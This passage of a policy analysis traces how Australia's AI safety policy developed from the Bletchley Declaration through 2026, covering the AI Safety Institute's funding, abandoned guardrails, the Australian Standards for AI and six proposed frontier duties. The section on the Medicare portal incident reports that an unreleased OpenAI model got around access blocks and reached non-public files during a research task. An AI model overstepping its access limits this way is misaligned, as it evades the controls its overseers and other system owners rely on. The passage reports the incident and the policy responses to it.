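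| Institute | Reported funding | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | A$29.9 million over four years | A$7.5 million |
| Canada | A$50 million over five years | A$10 million |
| Singapore | A$11 million a year | A$11 million |
| United Kingdom | A$120 million a year | A$120 million |

At Senate estimates hearings in 2026, Pocock said the government was "really out of step with most Australians" on AI. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, replied that the institute had received "substantial investment", that it was part of a department, as its British and Canadian counterparts were, and that it would "get stronger and better over time". Toby Walsh thought it would struggle to give meaningful advice at this level of funding, and Weatherall reported strong support at the July forum for a much larger budget.

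Ayres's comparison with Canada is reasonable. Australia has about two-thirds of Canada's population, so the two countries spend roughly the same per person. But testing a frontier model costs as much in Canberra as in London, and Britain spends about 16 times as much as Australia. The AISI also has to cover everyday harms and advise regulators, so testing gets only part of its A$7.5 million. That is probably enough to take part in joint tests and check some models independently, but not to examine every major release in depth.

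### Bletchley, Seoul or domestic politics

The most direct official link to Bletchley is in a November 2025 brief to ministers. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote that announcing the institute would "reaffirm" Australia's commitment to international cooperation as a signatory to the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul Declaration and the Paris Statement from the 2025 summit. This shows that officials saw the institute as consistent with Bletchley, but not that Bletchley was the reason for it. The department removed cabinet and deliberative passages before releasing the brief, so a fuller explanation may exist.

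The connection is less prominent in the public documents. In their press release, Ayres and Charlton mentioned the International Network but neither declaration. They justified the institute by the need to keep Australians safe and support public confidence in AI. Australia's AI Safety Institute describes itself as a key action under the National AI Plan, and mentions the Bletchley Declaration only as the text that the Seoul Declaration built on.

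There is a stronger case that Seoul led to the Australian institute than that Bletchley did. Australia's seat in the network came out of Seoul, and campaigners could cite the words "create or expand" agreed there against the government. But Australia signed in May 2024 and did not announce an institute for another 18 months. By then the government was also abandoning its plans for a general AI law and needed something else to offer on safety, so domestic politics probably decided the timing.

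The summits gave the new institute some existing work to build on. In November 2025 the department told ministers that parts of the AISI already existed, including its international work on AI safety. The institute was not yet testing frontier models in-house.

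## From a promise of risk-based policy to binding rules

The Australian government proposed legal duties for high-risk AI in September 2024, dropped the plan by December 2025, and announced a different set of duties, for frontier AI companies, in November 2026. Ministers closely linked this work to Bletchley only at the start.

### The interim response of January 2024

On 17 January 2024, eleven weeks after the summit, the Australian Government published its interim response to the 2023 consultation. One of its five principles for AI policy, headed "A trusted international partner", opens with "Australia will be consistent with the Bletchley Declaration". The principle covers "substantial risks to humanity from frontier AI" as well as high-risk uses and near-term harms. This is probably the most direct official link between the declaration and Australian regulation, but the principle is mainly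 about supporting action by other countries. A separate principle on duties for developers and deployers does not mention Bletchley.

The government also recognised "the need to consider specific obligations" for frontier or general-purpose models, a change from the use-based approach of the 2023 discussion paper. It drew its conclusions from the submissions, work across departments, and "global conversations at forums like the AI Safety Summit". The consultation had closed three months before Bletchley, and many submissions had already asked for preventive rules on frontier models. The government would probably have considered the subject anyway, though the summit may have made it harder to leave out.

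The options for testing were similar to the ideas in the testing statement. They included internal and external tests before and after release, continuing audits, and reporting of security vulnerabilities in AI systems. The Australian government, like the British government, overstated the testing statement, writing that Australia and others "agreed to test and evaluate the next generation of AI models".

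For the time being, however, the government gave priority to high-risk uses. In the accompanying release, *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, Husic justified possible mandatory rules by saying that Australians wanted stronger guardrails. He mentioned the summit only in a passage on working with other countries.

### The voluntary standard and the mandatory guardrails

That September, *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer* (Husic, 2024) announced the Voluntary AI Safety Standard and a proposals paper. The standard gave businesses practical guidance they could follow immediately. The paper contained a definition of high-risk AI, ten mandatory guardrails and three ways to put the guardrails into law. Parliament could add the guardrails to existing laws where needed, pass a framework law to adapt those laws together, or pass a single AI Act for the whole economy. The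 public had four weeks to comment, until 4 October.

The voluntary and mandatory guardrails were nearly the same, so a business that followed the voluntary standard would have been mostly ready for the law. Both sets included risk management, data governance, human oversight and record keeping. Under the proposals paper, organisations would have had to test a model or system before deploying it and monitor it afterwards. The last mandatory guardrail was a conformity assessment, a formal check that the organisation had complied with the others. The developer, an outside assessor or a public body could have carried it out, so the paper left open how much external evaluation the law would require.

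The proposals paper treated general-purpose models as a separate category of high risk because nobody can foresee all their uses. All ten guardrails would have applied to these models. This would have done much to fulfil the declaration's agenda item on risk-based policy, since the guardrails would have covered the most capable models whatever their use. They would also have covered many models well below the frontier.

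In his announcement, Husic cited public demand, businesses' wish for clarity, the work of an expert group, and similar steps in the EU, Japan, Singapore and the United States, but he did not mention Bletchley. The guardrails' design was also closer to the EU's AI Act, which combines rules for high-risk systems with rules for general-purpose models, than to anything in the declaration. Bletchley may have helped put frontier models on the agenda, but it did not provide a template for legislation.

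In November 2024 a Senate committee chaired by a Labor senator supported the most ambitious option, a dedicated AI law. Its *Final report* (Parliament of Australia, 2024) recommended that the law include a list of high-risk uses that explicitly covered general-purpose models. The opposition's members, McGrath and Reynolds, disagreed. In their *Dissenting report*, they wanted to protect national security, intellectual property and democratic institutions without limiting the opportunities AI might bring.

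### How the government set the guardrails aside

Husic left the ministry in May 2025, after Labor won the federal election and its factions renegotiated their shares of the cabinet. Tim Ayres took over the industry portfolio. The change removed the minister who had gone to Bletchley and proposed the guardrails, though it was not about AI policy.

In August the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, argued against the guardrails in an interim report called *Harnessing data and digital technology*. It estimated that AI could add about A$116 billion to the economy over a decade and warned that poorly designed rules could hold back investment. The commission advised the government to pause the guardrails until it had checked existing laws for gaps. It regarded AI-specific rules as a last resort for harms that technology-neutral law could not deal with.

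The National AI Plan of December 2025 followed much the same approach. Its safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, keeps established laws as the foundation and leaves each regulator in charge of AI harms in its own field. It does not mention the mandatory guardrails, which the government had dropped. The chapter refers to "foundational multilateral commitments" without naming Bletchley, and promises that the government will "not hesitate to intervene" if Australia needs more regulation.

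Supporters of this approach rightly pointed out that consumer, privacy and discrimination law already apply to decisions made with AI, and that the regulators who enforce them know their sectors. A Treasury review had found that Australians have the same consumer protections for AI products as for other goods and services. Targeted changes are also quicker to make than a general law, which could be out of date by the time it takes effect.

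The main argument on the other side came from the government's own interim response, which had found that existing laws "likely do not adequately prevent AI-facilitated harms before they occur". A regulator can act against an insurer that uses a biased model, but that does little about a model whose dangerous abilities nobody has checked. The plan left this problem to the AISI, although it had no enforcement powers.

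Husic, by then a backbencher, became the best-known critic within Labor. In August 2025 he argued for a single AI Act covering the whole economy, and by July 2026 he was complaining publicly about the lost time. The government did not respond to the Senate committee's final report until 1 April 2026, more than 16 months after its release. In that response, the Australian Government (2026) compared AI to electricity and other general-purpose technologies.

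The argument for relying on existing law was therefore much stronger for everyday uses of AI than for frontier models, which were the subject of Australia's promise at Bletchley. But the declaration gave Husic's side little support, because its qualifiers let the government present the National AI Plan as Australia's own risk-based policy. Economic caution and a change of minister were enough to stop the guardrails despite Australia's signature.

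### The Australian Standards for AI

On 15 July 2026 the Prime Minister returned to the idea of a national law in a speech at the University of Sydney, *AI in Australia's interests*. Albanese (2026) promised mandatory Australian Standards for AI and said he aimed to bring the legislation to Parliament early in 2027. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* called the announcement a significant change of policy. SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026) reported that the criticism quoted in its title came from inside Labor.

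The Standards at first mostly covered the physical and economic side of AI. Large data centres would have to pay for new power supply and grid connections, put at least as much energy into the grid as they took out, and use little water. Artists and journalists would keep control over whether companies could train models on their work. According to *Office of AI*, a page from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), a new office in the department would design the rules and also "unlock AI training in Australia".

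Safety was included but was not prominent. *AI in Australia's interests*, the release by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton that accompanied the speech, listed safety after energy and water among the requirements that companies would have to meet. The three promised to set out consumer safety priorities separately. Earlier in July, according to the law firm Maddocks, Charlton had distinguished everyday harms from frontier risks such as misaligned systems. The Standards as first announced had no specific rules for frontier risks.

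Albanese did not mention Bletchley. He compared AI with social media, which he thought governments had regulated a decade too late, and pointed to Australia's social media ban for under-16s as proof that the country could set an example. He also wanted to avoid "subcontracting our sovereignty and security to the control of foreign monopolies". His other reasons were jobs, investment, copyright and public acceptance of data centres.

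In one passage, Albanese came close to Husic's criticism, saying the government's response to AI had so far been "issue-by-issue, sector by sector" and now needed coordination, as civil aviation had in the 1920s. But he rejected legislating for every possible risk, which he thought could drive investment away. When state and territory leaders discussed the laws in August, National Cabinet agreed that governments needed to manage the effects of large data centres on energy, water and land use.

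Parliament also set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence that month. Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026), in *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, welcomed the government's support for what they called an opposition initiative. By then the parties routinely competed over AI, which put more immediate pressure on the government than the three-year-old Bletchley Declaration did.

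### The Medicare portal incident

The incident that brought frontier safety into the Standards had already happened, but the government did not yet know about it. On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines got around blocks on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal, a website with data from Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reached both public and non-public files. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reported that the model obtained no personal details and that the data was aggregated and later became public.

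OpenAI told the government in September, about three months later. It emailed a general inbox that staff check only once a day, according to The Straits Times. Albanese accepted that the direct consequences were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The government ordered departments to review outdated computer systems, as CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reported, and commissioned a rapid review of its own arrangements.

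PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, dated 24 September, describe the model's behaviour as "mis-aligned activity during an internet research task". The reviewers were to examine what companies must report, how agencies share information, and whether existing offences and penalties were adequate. The terms place the review in the context of the new Standards and of work towards common international rules for incident reporting, but do not mention Bletchley.

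In October the joint committee sent Albanese early advice. It recommended that independent experts inside leading AI companies report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also recommended that security agencies get early access to new models as a condition of companies training them in Australia. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the committee and said the company would support mandatory reporting. He added that staff could now stop training if a model accessed the internet in a way it should not.

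Neither of the 2023 texts would have required OpenAI to tell Australia anything. The declaration calls on developers to be open about their plans, but not to report what their models have done. The plan to share test results would not have helped either, because this model was still in training, may not have been tested by any government, and reached an Australian website without anyone in Australia using the model.

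The idea at Bletchley that came closest to addressing the risk from unreleased foreign models was government testing during training, which the participants left for later. Even the mandatory guardrails might not have helped, because they were mainly for AI on the Australian market. The testing statement depends on a division between countries that develop AI and countries that deploy it, and a country directly affected by an unreleased foreign model has no obvious place in that division.

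### Six duties and a regulator

On 10 November 2026 the government announced that it would add safety and security duties for frontier AI companies to the Standards and create a regulator to enforce them. The government defines these companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models, which is close to the declaration's definition of frontier AI. The table shows the six duties listed in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) beside the nearest passages in the texts Australia joined in 2023.

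| Duty proposed in November 2026 | Nearest passage in the 2023 texts |
|---|---|
| Keep security controls throughout development and deployment | Developers' "particularly strong responsibility" for safety (declaration) |
| Identify and reduce major risks from models | Developers' responsibility to design and carry out safety tests (testing statement) |
| Report cybersecurity incidents to the government | None |
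| Allow independent assessment of models | Governments' role in seeing that outsiders test models developed in their countries (testing statement) |
| Publish and maintain safety and security frameworks | Encouragement to be open about plans to measure, monitor and reduce harmful capabilities (declaration) |
| Respond to changing standards and rules | Plan to work towards shared standards (testing statement) |

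The similarities, which are strongest on independent assessment, are weak evidence that the 2023 texts influenced Australia's rules. By 2026 external testing and published safety frameworks were common ideas in AI policy, and Australia could have taken them from many places. The reporting duty, which had no equivalent in the 2023 texts, was the one most clearly connected with the Medicare incident. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* described the whole package as the government's response to that incident.

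This is probably right about the timing and much of the content, but it can't be the full explanation, since the government had already decided in July to legislate on AI. The incident gave the government a reason to extend a law about data centres and copyright to cover the behaviour of frontier models.

Bletchley may have had more influence indirectly, through the AISI, whose experience with joint tests came out of cooperation that began at the summits. The AISI would carry out the independent assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), while the new regulator could penalise companies that refused them. The institute could then rely on the regulator's legal powers. However, Prins Ralston, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, asked where the qualified testers were in the plan, a fair question given the institute's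 small budget.

The duties would also go beyond the testing statement by applying to all frontier companies that want to operate in Australia, according to The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Australia would therefore no longer depend on the country where a model was developed. If the final law applies the duties to companies and not just to the models they sell locally, it could also cover an unreleased model like the one in June. A company that stayed out of the Australian market could still avoid the duties.

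### What is law in December 2026

None of the six duties is law. The government has proposed the regulator but not established it, although some reports, including So's, say it has. It has not set the size of the penalties or a deadline for companies to report an incident. Its target for the Standards legislation is early 2027, but EconoTimes reported that the government had set no date for introducing the new duties and planned to consult further first.

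The government has accepted all 18 recommendations from the rapid review but has withheld the full report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Accepting the recommendations does not create new obligations for companies. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) explained that officials are only to consider a mandatory reporting system with deadlines.

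The recommendations on criminal law are similarly tentative. Officials are to consider penalties for the worst breaches of regulation and a separate "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Several Australian experts had called for OpenAI's prosecution over the June incident. When reporters asked Albanese whether the company had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

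For now, the binding rules are the general laws the National AI Plan relies on, such as privacy and consumer law, and more specific measures such as online safety codes and a criminal ban on non-consensual deepfakes. These laws can apply to a frontier company's products or conduct, but they do not require the company to let the AISI test a model for dangerous capabilities. The Voluntary AI Safety Standard never had legal force, and the National AI Centre's 2025 *Guidance for AI Adoption* is also voluntary.

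The joint committee's final report could still influence the bill. It makes more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reports that these include conditions on companies that train advanced models in Australia. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, thought the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain, and she wanted to attract model training to the country.
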